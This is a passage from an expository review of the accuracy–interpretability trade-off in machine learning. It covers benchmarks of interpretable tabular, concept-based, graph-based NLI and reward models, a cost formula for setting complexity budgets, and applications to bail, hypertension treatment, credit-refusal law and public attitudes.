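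Kruschel and colleagues used 68,500 runs to search for the best settings for every model, about 245 per model on each dataset. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This contradicts the belief that only a black box can be highly accurate, but a black box could still be the most accurate model on any particular dataset. They judged interpretability by examining the models' graphs and did not measure it numerically.

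*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, covers 143 papers and 430 datasets. Neither additive models nor neural networks were consistently better on the most commonly reported measures. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features, but their advantage narrowed over time.

Averages over many datasets do not show how the price changes as a model gets simpler. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives a price curve for one task, which is to predict from 72 features whether a day will have high ozone levels. It uses three proxies at once: how many features the model uses, how many pairs of features interact, and how many features have a non-monotone effect, meaning that a higher value sometimes raises the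 prediction and sometimes lowers it. These are four of the models it found:

| Features used | Share of possible interactions | Features with a non-monotone effect | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0.802 |
| 3 | none | 3 | 0.841 |
| 5 | none | 1 | 0.878 |
| 16 | 0.4% | 11 | 0.873 |

A user who can follow only one feature loses 0.076 in AUC compared with a user who can follow five. The 16-feature model is on the published front even though it is worse than the five-feature model on every measure, presumably because the search chose models using different data from the data used to calculate the published AUC. These results show no benefit to users from the eleven extra features.

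### The price of moving to a simpler readable model

Sometimes the choice is between two models that people can read. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Nine of the methods predict a number and were tested on 137 datasets, and the other seven give a yes-or-no answer and were tested on 79. The results show how much accuracy a user loses by moving from one readable model to a simpler one. They don't show how much is lost by choosing an interpretable model over a black box, because the study included no black boxes.

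For predicting a number, the loss of accuracy was often substantial. The explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model, ranked first in accuracy, followed by a group made up of symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and two other methods that can fit curves. Linear models were near the bottom. But some simplifications lost almost no accuracy. The explainable boosting machine was not significantly more accurate than symbolic regression, and ordinary linear regression was not significantly more accurate than the Lasso, which used fewer coefficients. When a single feature was closely related to the outcome, all the methods were about equally accurate.

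For yes-or-no answers, most of the methods performed similarly. The explainable boosting machine had a slight lead, and naive Bayes, a simple method based on probabilities, did badly on most datasets. In a comparison of two ways to train decision trees, GOSDT, which searches for a provably optimal small tree, produced much smaller trees than the usual method of choosing one split at a time, and they were only slightly less accurate. Its main drawback was that training took about a hundred times as long. Billa and colleagues use "interpretability tax" to mean this extra training time, not a loss of accuracy.

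Symbolic regression seems to lose more accuracy from limiting complexity as the amount of data grows. It did very well on small datasets but lost ground to other methods on large ones, and its formulas stayed short however much data it had. Longer searches did not help, so Billa and colleagues attribute the problem to the rule for choosing among formulas, which probably penalises length too heavily.

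They also tested whether an analyst could predict the loss of accuracy without training both models. They trained another model to estimate the difference in accuracy between two methods from a dataset's properties, such as its size and how well a straight line fits it. This worked fairly well when the outcome was a number but failed when it was a yes-or-no answer, as it is in most decisions about loans or diagnoses. For those decisions, the analyst has to train both models and compare them.

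The loss in accuracy can also change after deployment. When Billa and colleagues tested the models on data with a different mix of outcomes from the training data, polynomial models and decision trees fell in the rankings for predicting numbers, while the Lasso held up better. A user who chose the Lasso may therefore lose less accuracy than a test on data similar to the training data would suggest.

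### Pretrained models for tables

The black boxes in Kruschel and colleagues' comparison learn each dataset from scratch, whereas a pretrained tabular model has already learned from a very large number of synthetic datasets. It takes the user's past cases and the new case as input and predicts in a single pass, with no further training. If such models are much more accurate than CatBoost and XGBoost, the earlier comparisons understate how much accuracy users now lose by choosing an additive model.

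*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) tested several pretrained models on 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The most accurate of them, TabICL, averaged 83.3% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for CatBoost and 81.0% for XGBoost. TabICL made about a tenth fewer mistakes than CatBoost.

This suggests the gap has widened, by about two percentage points if additive models still keep up with CatBoost. The evidence is indirect, because the test included no additive models. CatBoost and XGBoost also ran with default settings, and might have done better with the kind of search Kruschel and colleagues carried out. Pretraining can help readable models too. Miftachov and colleagues mention GAMformer, which is pretrained to produce the curves of an additive model in a single pass.

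Their own method, KernelICL, makes a pretrained model interpretable in a different way, by basing each prediction openly on past cases. TabICL converts each case into a list of 512 numbers, which a small neural network then turns into a prediction. KernelICL replaces this final network with a weighted average of past outcomes:

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here yᵢ is 1 if past case i had the outcome and 0 if it did not. The weights add up to 1, and past cases whose numbers are closer to the new case's get more weight. In the simplest version, the k nearest cases share the weight equally and the others get none. If three of the five nearest patients had diabetes, the prediction is 60%.

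The interpretability loss is the perplexity of the weights, which is 2 raised to the power of their entropy in bits. It works as an effective number of cases. Five equal weights have a perplexity of 5. Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have an entropy of 1.5 bits and a perplexity of 2.8, so the reader has slightly fewer than three cases to consider. The table shows the average accuracy on the 55 datasets:

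| Model | Perplexity, as a share of past cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL with a retrained final network | – | 82.9% |
| KernelICL, weights that fall smoothly with distance | 28.6% | 82.9% |
| KernelICL, k chosen for accuracy | 11.9% | 82.8% |
| KernelICL, k = 5 | 0.28% | 81.3% |

Replacing the final network with a weighted average reduces accuracy by almost nothing. Limiting the average to five cases reduces it by 1.6 percentage points, which leaves the model about as accurate as CatBoost. The pretrained network makes a large difference. In Miftachov and colleagues' plot of accuracy against perplexity, KernelICL was about five points more accurate than an ordinary nearest-neighbour method that relied on a similar share of the cases.

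Their plot measures perplexity as a share of the past cases, which makes datasets of different sizes comparable but does not show how many cases a person would have to read. At a limit of 10%, a doctor would have to look at 49 of the 491 past patients in the diabetes dataset. In the largest dataset, a survey of airline passengers, the same limit would allow more than 8,000 cases, far more than anyone would read. A fixed number of cases, such as five, is a better limit for a human reader.

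The perplexity also leaves out the neural network that decides which cases are similar, just as the count in L2X left out the selector. This network has access to the past outcomes, so it could in principle predict the new case's outcome first and then place the case near past cases with that outcome. The neighbours would then show the reader what the network predicted but not why.

Miftachov and colleagues give some evidence that the similarities are meaningful. In the diabetes data, the neighbours KernelICL chose were much more alike in blood glucose and body mass index, two main risk factors, than those an ordinary nearest-neighbour method chose, but less alike in skin thickness and insulin. With five neighbours, KernelICL classified 75.3% of the 154 test patients correctly and the ordinary method 68.8%, a difference of ten patients. The researchers say further clinical work is needed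 to establish whether the network has learned anything about causes.

### Concepts with a side channel

For images, a single feature is the colour of one pixel, so the user learns little from counting them. A concept bottleneck model first uses a neural network to recognise concepts that people have names for, such as whiskers and a tail, and then predicts "cat" from those concepts alone. It is less accurate if the list of concepts omits something important. Many newer models therefore add a side channel, which passes extra information from the image straight to the final prediction. This can raise accuracy to about the level of a black box, but nobody can interpret that extra information.

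In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure how much a model depends on its side channel. They make each prediction twice, once normally and once with the side channel replaced by information that does not depend on the image. The sidechannel independence score is the share of cases in which the two predictions agree.

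The score sets limits on how much accuracy is lost when the side channel is switched off. Suppose a model with a yes-or-no output is 90% accurate and has a score of 60%. Switching off the side channel reverses 40% of its predictions. Only 10% of all predictions were wrong, so at most 10% can change from wrong to right, and at least 30% must change from right to wrong. Accuracy therefore falls to between 50% and 70%, a loss of 20 to 40 percentage points. With a score of 95%, the loss could not exceed 5 points.

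An analyst has to estimate the score from a sample. Debot and Marra give the example of a 60% score on 1,000 test cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 62%. But the formula they use gives an interval from about 56% to 64%, and narrowing it to 58% to 62% would take about 4,600 cases.

They found that existing models trained only for accuracy depend heavily on their side channels. To reduce this dependence, they add a penalty during training for any difference between the two predictions. The weight on this penalty has the same role as λ in c(m) + λL(m).

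A model may depend on its side channel even if the concepts contain all the necessary information. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear model cannot represent this rule from the concepts alone, because each concept would have to raise the score when it is alone and lower it when the other is also present, so the model has to rely on the side channel. A neural network could learn the rule from the two concepts alone, but the user could no longer see how it combined them. Users who only need to know which concepts the model used can therefore use the network without losing accuracy, while those who also need to follow the calculation must do without it and may lose accuracy.

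### Sentences turned into graphs

Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, measured the price of making a language model work from a list of simple facts instead of ordinary text. The task is natural language inference. Given two sentences, the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their system works in four steps:

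1. One language model breaks each sentence into short statements that each express a single fact.
2. Another converts each statement into triples, which consist of two terms and one of 28 permitted relations, such as "park, at location, outdoors".
3. A program adds related triples from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge.
4. A third language model, with 0.8 billion parameters, reads all the triples and gives the answer.

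For example, the first sentence describes two young girls playing soccer in a park while their coach watches, and the second says that the children are outdoors. The last model receives only twelve triples. Two of them, from ConceptNet, state that a girl is a child and that a park is outdoors. An auditor can check whether each triple follows from its sentence and whether the added facts justify the conclusion. If the answer is wrong, the auditor can correct a triple and rerun the last step.

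Boufouss and colleagues define the price of interpretability as the accuracy lost compared with the same 0.8-billion-parameter model trained on the original sentences. They measured it on SNLI, whose first sentences are simple image captions, and on the three parts of ANLI, which have longer passages and second sentences that people wrote to fool strong models. The table also shows the price relative to RoBERTa-large, an older language model that reads the text. A negative price means the graph system was more accurate. All figures are in percentage points.

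| Baseline | SNLI | ANLI 1 | ANLI 2 | ANLI 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, reading text | 1.9 | 13.9 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, published results | – | 17.3 | 2.7 | −1.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained by Boufouss and colleagues | 0.2 | 1.5 | −10.3 | −10.6 |

On the third part of ANLI, the loss in accuracy ranges from 9 points to below −10, although the graph system is the same in every row. The negative figures in the last row mean little, because that row's version of RoBERTa-large was right only about 36% of the time on the last two parts, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

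The accuracy losses in the first row also take away a larger share of the model's advantage over guessing on the harder data. The text model was right 55.3% of the time on the third part of ANLI, 22 points more often than guessing, so a loss of 9 points is about two-fifths of that advantage. On SNLI, the loss is only 3% of the advantage.

The accuracy loss of 1.9 points on SNLI is uncertain. Boufouss and colleagues trained the graph model three times, with accuracies of 89.2%, 89.4% and 90.4%, but trained the text model only once. Depending on the graph run, the drop in accuracy is between 1.2 and 2.4 points. Two of the three graph runs also stopped before the end of training. This kind of variation is too small to explain the drops in accuracy on ANLI.

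More training data would probably not recover much of the accuracy lost on ANLI. Adding about 600,000 training pairs raised the graph model's accuracy there by an average of only 0.6 points. The loss is therefore mostly approximation error, caused by what the triples cannot express. For example, "in 1953" and "since 1953" produce the same triple. The system also allows at most eight triples per statement, so it can lose details that the answer depends on.

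Giving the last model both the text and the triples raised its accuracy on SNLI slightly, from 91.6% with text alone to 92.1%. But its answer could then depend only on the text, so an auditor who checked the triples would not know whether they had affected the answer.

Even without the text, the auditor can read the triples but cannot fully follow how the model draws its conclusion from them, because the model is still a neural network. Boufouss and colleagues did not test whether people find the triples easy to read. They suggest a study in which people repair wrong answers by editing the triples.

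### Reward models that specialise

A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and developers use these scores in training. Some reward models contain several experts, each with its own way of scoring, and a router that sets each expert's weight for each prompt. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* that ordinary training gives all the experts nearly equal weight on every prompt, so nobody can tell what any one of them is for.

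They kept the architecture and the data fixed but added three terms to the training objective. The terms reward the router for relying on few experts for each prompt, for using all the experts about equally often overall, and for having experts whose preferences differ. The resulting sparse model was easier to describe but somewhat less accurate:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Sparse training |
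|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on prompts from four subject areas | 72.9% | 70.2% |
| Share of an expert's top prompts that belong to its main area | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on a large general dataset | 84.8% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy after adapting to a particular preference | 53.5% | 72.1% |

Accuracy fell by 2.7 points on the first dataset and 1.0 on the second. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss on the first mainly to the router, which often didn't give the best expert the most weight for prompts in the two broadest areas.

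They base their claim that interpretability does more than reduce accuracy on the last row of the table. They adapted the models trained on the general dataset to preferences such as humour or scientific rigour, using 50 examples to adjust only the weights that the router gives the experts. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points for the sparse model and by 9.6 points for the ordinary one. Reweighting experts has little effect when they all score answers in much the same way.

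The size of this gain depends on the test. Several of the preferences contradict what most people want, and before adapting, both models did worse than chance on average. On another dataset, which represents individual users, the sparse model gained only 2.5 points and the ordinary one lost 0.7. After adapting, the sparse model was also less accurate than the ordinary one for users who wanted factual accuracy, at 83.6% compared with 89.2%.

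An algorithm adjusted the weights without using any description of the experts, so the gain came from specialisation rather than human understanding. Specialisation also makes the experts easier to describe. By contrast, in the work on New York's manholes, engineers understood the model and their comments improved it. A developer could still use the descriptions, for instance to notice that the router gives a lot of weight to an expert on illegal requests.

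Wang and colleagues asked five annotators to look at the ten prompts on which each of several experts had the most weight. The annotators rated from 1 to 5 how clear the pattern in the prompts was and how well a written description matched it. The sparse model got the highest ratings for both, and its lead in clarity was statistically significant. The annotators judged when the model uses each expert, but not how an expert arrives at a score, which depends on a language model with about three billion parameters.

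### What each study held fixed

Three of these studies compare an interpretable model with a close equivalent and also report results for other baselines. The table gives both prices in percentage points:

| Interpretable model | Price against a close equivalent | Price against another baseline |
|---|---|---|
| KernelICL with smooth weights | 0.04 (same network, ordinary final stage) | 0.46 (TabICL, averaging 32 versions) |
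| Graph system on SNLI | 1.9 (same model, reading text) | 0.2 (RoBERTa-large) |
| Sparse reward model, four subject areas | 2.7 (same experts, ordinary training) | 0.5 (a model with no separate experts) |
| Sparse reward model, general dataset | 1.0 (same experts, ordinary training) | −0.3 (a model with no separate experts) |

If an interpretable model and its unrestricted equivalent have the same network, data and training, only the restriction can explain a difference in their accuracy. This is the right comparison for researchers who want to know whether a particular way of making models interpretable is wasteful.

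Someone choosing a model needs to know how it compares with the best alternative they could use. Against the most accurate version of TabICL, KernelICL's loss in accuracy is more than ten times as large, because that version averages 32 sets of predictions and KernelICL gives up this averaging to keep its weights readable. But a hospital that now uses CatBoost with default settings would gain 1.4 points by switching to KernelICL. Boufouss and colleagues say they did not compare their system with the best available models, so a company that could use a much larger language model would have to measure for itself how much accuracy it would lose by choosing their system.

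A fair comparison also requires a well-configured baseline. According to Billa and colleagues, Kraus and colleagues introduced a new additive model and found that it could outperform the explainable boosting machine. Billa and colleagues found the opposite, and attribute the earlier result to a setting that prevented the explainable boosting machine from using any interactions between features. A weak black-box baseline can similarly make the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model look small.

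Among these studies, only Wang and colleagues report a measurement on people. Five annotators gave ratings, but the study did not measure how quickly or accurately anyone used the model. Kruschel and colleagues examined the graphs themselves. Other studies used proxies: the number of coefficients or nodes, the perplexity of the weights, and the share of predictions that stay the same without a side channel. Boufouss and colleagues did not quantify interpretability and treated any system that answers from triples alone as interpretable.

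These accuracy losses therefore can't be compared. A KernelICL user loses 1.6 points and gets a list of five cases instead of a black box, while an auditor of the graph system loses 1.9 points and gets about a dozen triples to check. Nobody has measured which of these saves more work. The study that Boufouss and colleagues suggest would be a start. If the researchers recorded how long people take to find and correct a faulty triple, and how often they succeed, they could compare the accuracy lost with the time an auditor saves.

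## How an application sets its complexity budget

To compare lost accuracy with saved time, an organisation has to express both in the same unit, most obviously money. The comparison sets the application's complexity budget, which is the highest interpretability loss its model may have. The doctors at the sleep laboratory used their judgement to choose a budget of five features. An organisation can calculate its budget if it knows roughly what its mistakes and its staff's time cost.

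### The cost of a decision

When people use a model to make a decision, the expected cost is

(cost of an error × error rate) + (cost of a minute × minutes of reading × share of cases read)

A more complex model usually makes fewer errors but takes longer to read. The table compares three models with 3, 8 and 20 features. All the numbers are invented. The example assumes that a minute of reading costs 3 and that someone reads every case.

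| Size | Error rate | Minutes | Total if an error costs 50 | Total if it costs 200 | Total if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0.25 | 7.75 | 28.75 | 140.75 |
| 8 | 11% | 1 | 8.50 | 25.00 | 113.00 |
| 20 | 10% | 4 | 17.00 | 32.00 | 112.00 |

The best size is 3 features when an error costs 50, 8 when it costs 200 and 20 when it costs 1,000. Going from 3 features to 8 prevents errors in 3% of cases and adds 2.25 in reading time, so it is worthwhile if an error costs more than 2.25/0.03 = 75. Going from 8 to 20 prevents errors in another 1% of cases and adds 9 in reading time, so it is worthwhile if an error costs more than 9/0.01 = 900. An analyst who knows only that an error costs between 100 and 800 can therefore still tell that 8 features is best.

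If staff read only one case in ten, the two thresholds fall to 7.5 and 90, and the model with 20 features becomes the best choice when an error costs 200. A bank whose analysts look only at blocked payments can therefore justify a more complicated model than a hospital ward where nurses work out every score by hand.

Dividing the expression by the cost of an error gives the familiar form c(m) + λL(m), where L(m) is now the reading time in minutes and λ is the cost of a minute times the share of cases read, divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs 200, λ is 3/200 = 0.015, so a model that takes an extra minute to read has to prevent errors in at least 1.5% of cases to justify the added time. Minimising a weighted sum still misses models on non-convex parts of the Pareto front, but that does not matter here because the sum is what the organisation pays.

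For a score that staff work out at the bedside, the minutes should include the time spent collecting the inputs. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) points out that medical rules with few inputs require fewer tests, which saves time and money and, in triage, lives. Staff also misread values and make mistakes in addition. Suppose these slips add half a percentage point to the error rate for each feature. The error rates become 15.5%, 15% and 20%, and at 1,000 per error the totals are 155.75, 153 and 212, so the best size falls from 20 features to 8.

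Errors this frequent are plausible, since staff often miscalculate the early warning score, although many wrong totals would not change what the nurse does. Real bedside scores have complexity budgets of about this size. The stroke and sleep apnoea scores have five items each, and the early warning score has seven.

### Errors that readers catch

So far, reading a model has cost time without preventing any errors. But people often read a model's reasoning in order to notice when it is wrong, and they may notice more with a simple model. Suppose that readers catch and correct 40% of the errors of the smallest model, 20% of the middle one's and 5% of the largest one's. If an error costs 1,000, the totals change as follows:

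| Size | Errors before reading | Errors after reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 8.4% | 84.75 |
| 8 | 11% | 8.8% | 91.00 |
| 20 | 10% | 9.5% | 107.00 |

The smallest model now leaves the fewest errors and takes the least time to read, so it is the best choice however serious an error is. Higher stakes increase its advantage, whereas in the first table they favoured the largest model.

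When errors are so expensive that reading time hardly matters, a small model is better than a large one if

e_small × (1 − q_small) < e_large × (1 − q_large)

where e is a model's error rate and q is the share of its errors that readers catch. If readers catch 5% of the errors of the model with 20 features, they have to catch more than 32% of the errors of the model with 3 features to make it the better of the two.

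Readers may also overturn correct predictions. If they overturned 3% of the small model's correct predictions, its final error rate would rise from 8.4% to 11.0%. Its total would be 110.55, which is more than the large model's 107 if readers leave that model's correct predictions alone. An analyst therefore has to measure how many correct predictions readers overturn as well as how many errors they catch.

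### Accuracy or understanding when the stakes are high

Both sides in a dispute about high-stakes decisions can find support in these numbers. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accurate and reliable decisions matter more in medicine than understandable ones, according to Sina Fazelpour's *Disciplining Deliberation*. London adds that hospitals can achieve many of the aims of interpretability in other ways. For example, they can make a model safer by checking that it is accurate on varied datasets. Rudin concludes instead that when the stakes are high, developers should use models that people can understand from the start.

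London and Rudin disagree partly about error rates, because Rudin doubts that an understandable model has to be less accurate. But even if it is less accurate, as in the tables, someone who wants to avoid wrong decisions could hold either position. London's conclusion is right if readers catch about the same share of errors with either model, and Rudin's is right if they catch enough additional errors with the simpler one to make up for its lower accuracy. A trial can measure the difference between those shares, after subtracting the harm from wrong corrections.

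Fazelpour thinks London overlooks that medical models usually support a doctor who makes the decision, so the combined accuracy of doctor and model is what matters. Research on teams suggests that this can differ greatly from the accuracy of either alone. A well-chosen group can do better than its best member, but it loses this advantage if the members have the same strengths and weaknesses. A doctor who relies on the same few test results as the model will probably miss the same cases, while one who has examined the patient may have information that the model lacks.

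The existing evidence does not show that readers of simple models catch many errors. In the experiments on apartment prices, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected fewer of its mistakes than people who could not, though the participants were lay people and saw only the facts on the screen. For a hospital, the relevant trial would compare the final decisions doctors make for real patients when using each model.

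Rudin also argues that experts who understand a model can help improve it over time, as they did in the work on New York's manholes. This benefit does not depend on catching individual errors. But Fazelpour cites research in which an updated model, though more accurate overall, did worse in cases where users had justifiably come to rely on the old version. The share of errors that readers catch may therefore change with each version, and a hospital would have to measure it again.

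### Releasing defendants before trial

The stakes are also high when a judge decides whether a defendant has to post bail to stay out of jail until the trial. Jung and colleagues studied 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences in a large American city. They developed a method that they call select, regress and round. The analyst selects a few features and fits a logistic regression, then rescales the coefficients so that the largest is 10 and rounds them to whole numbers. With two features, age and the number of earlier court dates that the defendant missed, the result is this:

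| Age | Points | Missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

Suppose the court releases everyone with fewer than 10.5 points. A 35-year-old defendant who has missed two court dates gets 2 + 8 = 10 points and is released. A 22-year-old who has missed one court date gets 6 + 6 = 12 points and has to post bail.

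The researchers also trained a random forest on all 64 features except race, and it did almost no better than the points. Every feature after the second would therefore take time to read and prevent hardly any errors, so two features are enough whether an error costs 50 or 1,000. High stakes do not justify a large budget if the extra complexity doesn't improve the predictions.

In this application, the court can make two kinds of error, which do different amounts of harm. It may release someone who then fails to appear, or require bail from someone who would have appeared anyway. The judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants missed a court date. With a limit of 10.5 points, the rule would release an estimated 84% without bail, and an estimated 13.6% of all defendants would miss a court date. Per 1,000 defendants, 150 fewer would have to post bail and 3 more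 would miss a court date. The rule is therefore better than the judges' practice unless one missed court date is worse than requiring bail from 50 people.

Nobody can observe how a defendant would have behaved if the judge had decided differently. Jung and colleagues therefore used the actual outcome where the rule and the judge agreed, and an estimate from a statistical model where they disagreed. This works only if defendants with the same records would behave alike under the same decision. If judges set bail for some people because of warning signs that the records leave out, the rule would lead to more missed court dates than estimated. The researchers report that their conclusions are robust to hidden differences of this kind.

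Judges did not seem to use what they knew very well. Some released more than 90% of defendants and others only 50%. They released young defendants who had missed four or more court dates about as often as older ones who had missed one. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes research by Dhami and Ayton, who found that simple decision trees with a few cues could accurately reproduce British bail decisions. If judges use so few cues, they may have little to add to a points rule. But the same paper argues that judges should decide more individually when important information, including morally relevant information, is not readily available to an algorithm.

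Jung and colleagues compared the rule alone with judges alone. A court that let judges override the rule would also need to know how many of the rule's errors judges would correct and how many of its correct predictions they would overturn.

### Treating high blood pressure

A complexity budget can also restrict a model's shape instead of its size. Garcia and colleagues plan ten years of treatment for high blood pressure with a Markov decision process, in which a patient moves between health states each year with probabilities that depend on the treatment. Doctors can choose among 196 treatments of up to five drugs each. The software looks for the policy (a rule that assigns a treatment to each state) with the highest expected quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year.

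The best policy may treat healthier patients more aggressively than sicker ones, which doctors could find hard to accept. A monotone policy never does this, because it requires the treatment to be at least as intensive in a worse state. Garcia and colleagues define the price of interpretability as

(expected life years under the best policy) − (expected life years under the best interpretable policy)

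The restriction also makes the best policy depend on how common each state is at the start. Under a monotone policy, a strong treatment in a mild state requires an equally strong one in every worse state, so choosing a policy means weighing the benefit to some patients against the harm to others.

Ranking all 196 treatments by strength is partly arbitrary, because several drugs lower blood pressure by nearly the same amount. Garcia and colleagues therefore propose a looser rule. They group the states into four classes (healthy, heart disease, stroke, or both) and the treatments by number of drugs. Patients in a worse class must get at least as many drugs, but the rule doesn't restrict which ones. If the classes follow the original order, every monotone policy also satisfies this rule, so the best policy under the looser rule performs at least as well as the best monotone policy.

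Garcia and colleagues simulated these policies with 4,590 survey records that represent 66.5 million Americans aged 40 to 60. Compared with current guidelines, both kinds of interpretable policy saved more than 3,246 quality-adjusted life years per 100,000 patients, or about 12 days per patient. The researchers describe the price of interpretability as low. It was zero for some patients, such as a 45-year-old with normal blood pressure and no major risk factors, for whom all the policies recommended no treatment.

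Whether even a small loss in performance is worth accepting depends on how often doctors follow the policy, since patients get no benefit from a plan that their doctor rejects. As an invented example, suppose that the interpretable policy achieves 95% of the best policy's improvement over the guidelines, and that doctors would follow the best policy for 60% of patients. The interpretable policy then does more good if doctors follow it for more than 0.60/0.95 = 63% of patients. Garcia and colleagues expect interpretable policies to be more acceptable, but their results come from simulations, not from doctors' choices.

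### Reasons for refusing credit

In lending, the law partly determines the complexity budget. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sets no fixed number of reasons, but in *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

One method the CFPB accepts compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 5 points for payment history, 10 for income and 8 for length of residence, and the averages are 30, 22 and 10. The shortfalls are 25, 12 and 2, so the lender would name payment history first and income second. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable even if the applicant cannot tell whether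 it was too short or too long.

The figure of four applies to the reasons a lender states, so a lender can use a scorecard of 30 factors and still comply. But the stated reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and they must include every principal one. This is easier when a model's refusals usually result from three or four large shortfalls than when they result from fifteen small ones added together.

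European law requires more than a list of factors. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so that she can contest the decision. The firm must provide it even if its calculations are complex.

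An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the firm to disclose, among other things, its formula and the value it had assigned to the woman for each factor. The European judges held that neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Publishing a model does not, then, satisfy the duty to explain it. The judges suggested that telling the woman how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. For a large neural network, computing an exact answer to this kind of question may take far too long, so a legal rule about explanations can limit which models a lender can use.

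The explanation also has to be true. According to the Austrian court, the information the firm gave the woman suggested she was creditworthy, although the actual assessment had found the opposite. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that a firm that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show that part to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

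A more accurate model does not release a lender from these duties, so they do not belong in the cost formula. The analyst should first discard every model whose refusals the lender could not explain as the law requires, and then choose the lowest-cost model from the rest.

### What people accept

The law sets a minimum, but people may want more interpretability than it requires, or may prefer accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. When people rated only the importance of explainability, parole decisions scored highest, with a median of 5 out of 5, and organising pictures scored lowest, with 2. In one experiment that varied the description of the same application, such as allocating vaccines, high stakes raised the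 rating by 0.85 points and scarcity of the resource raised it by 0.49. Ratings stayed above the middle of the scale for systems with anything from 60% to 90% accuracy.

The answers changed when people had to trade accuracy against explainability. They moved a slider between a completely accurate system that was not at all explainable and a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. On average they preferred accuracy, and this preference was slightly stronger when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. In the largest study, with 1,344 people, the effects of stakes and scarcity were extremely small.

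The cost formula offers a way to reconcile these attitudes, which Nussberger and colleagues call capricious. It multiplies the cost of an error by the share of errors that remain after reading. As that cost rises, an accurate model becomes more valuable, and so does a model whose errors people can catch. Which matters more depends on error rates and catch rates, and people using the slider were not given either.

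The choice on the slider was also extreme, because a system with no accuracy is useless however clear it is. The researchers add that their definition of accuracy mentioned mistakes, which may have made people value accuracy more. The results are therefore a poor guide to whether people would accept a loss of one or two percentage points in accuracy.

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people much more time and information. They studied two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members of the public who heard expert witnesses and deliberated for five days. The jurors chose among three systems. One was less accurate than human experts but fully explained its decisions, one matched the experts and gave a partial explanation, and one was better than the experts but explained nothing. The table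 shows how the 36 jurors voted:

| Decision | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

High stakes alone can't explain this pattern, since a wrong decision in criminal justice can also do great harm. Jurors based their choices more on what people could do with an explanation. A rejected candidate could use it to improve the next application, and an offender could learn what to work on. One juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came up. Jurors also doubted whether accuracy meant much in recruitment, because there may be no single best person for a job. In criminal justice, some thought the data were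 too subjective.

The cost formula leaves out this benefit to the person affected by the decision, but an analyst can add it. Suppose the firm rejects 80% of candidates, the 8-feature model allows an explanation worth 20 to each rejected candidate, and the 20-feature model allows no useful explanation. If each error costs 1,000 and nobody catches errors, the cost of the smaller model falls from 113 to 97, well below the larger model's 112.

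PANELFIT's *Opting for the technical solution*, a guide for developers, ranks the sectors much as the jurors did. It says that accuracy may matter more than explainability in health care, that explainability is much more important in policing, and that both matter about equally in recruitment. In any sector, the guide advises developers to choose an understandable model over an opaque one that performs equally well.

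A ranking by sector may be too coarse. *Disciplining Deliberation* cites Babic and colleagues, who put accuracy first for diagnosis but would give up some of it when allocating resources, to make the procedure fair. Kidneys are a scarce resource, yet 33 of the 36 jurors chose the system that gave no explanations. One juror objected that its data would favour patients who were already healthier.

The votes are only a rough guide to any sector's budget. Some witnesses in the health scenarios spoke for patients, while those in the other two scenarios were professionals who would use the systems, and this may have influenced the jurors. In recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. Doctors might also vote differently from patients. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey by Diprose and colleagues in which 88%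 of 170 physicians preferred explainable systems, although they were not asked to give up any accuracy. Doctors have their own reasons to want an explanation, since they may have to answer for a decision and explain it to the patient.

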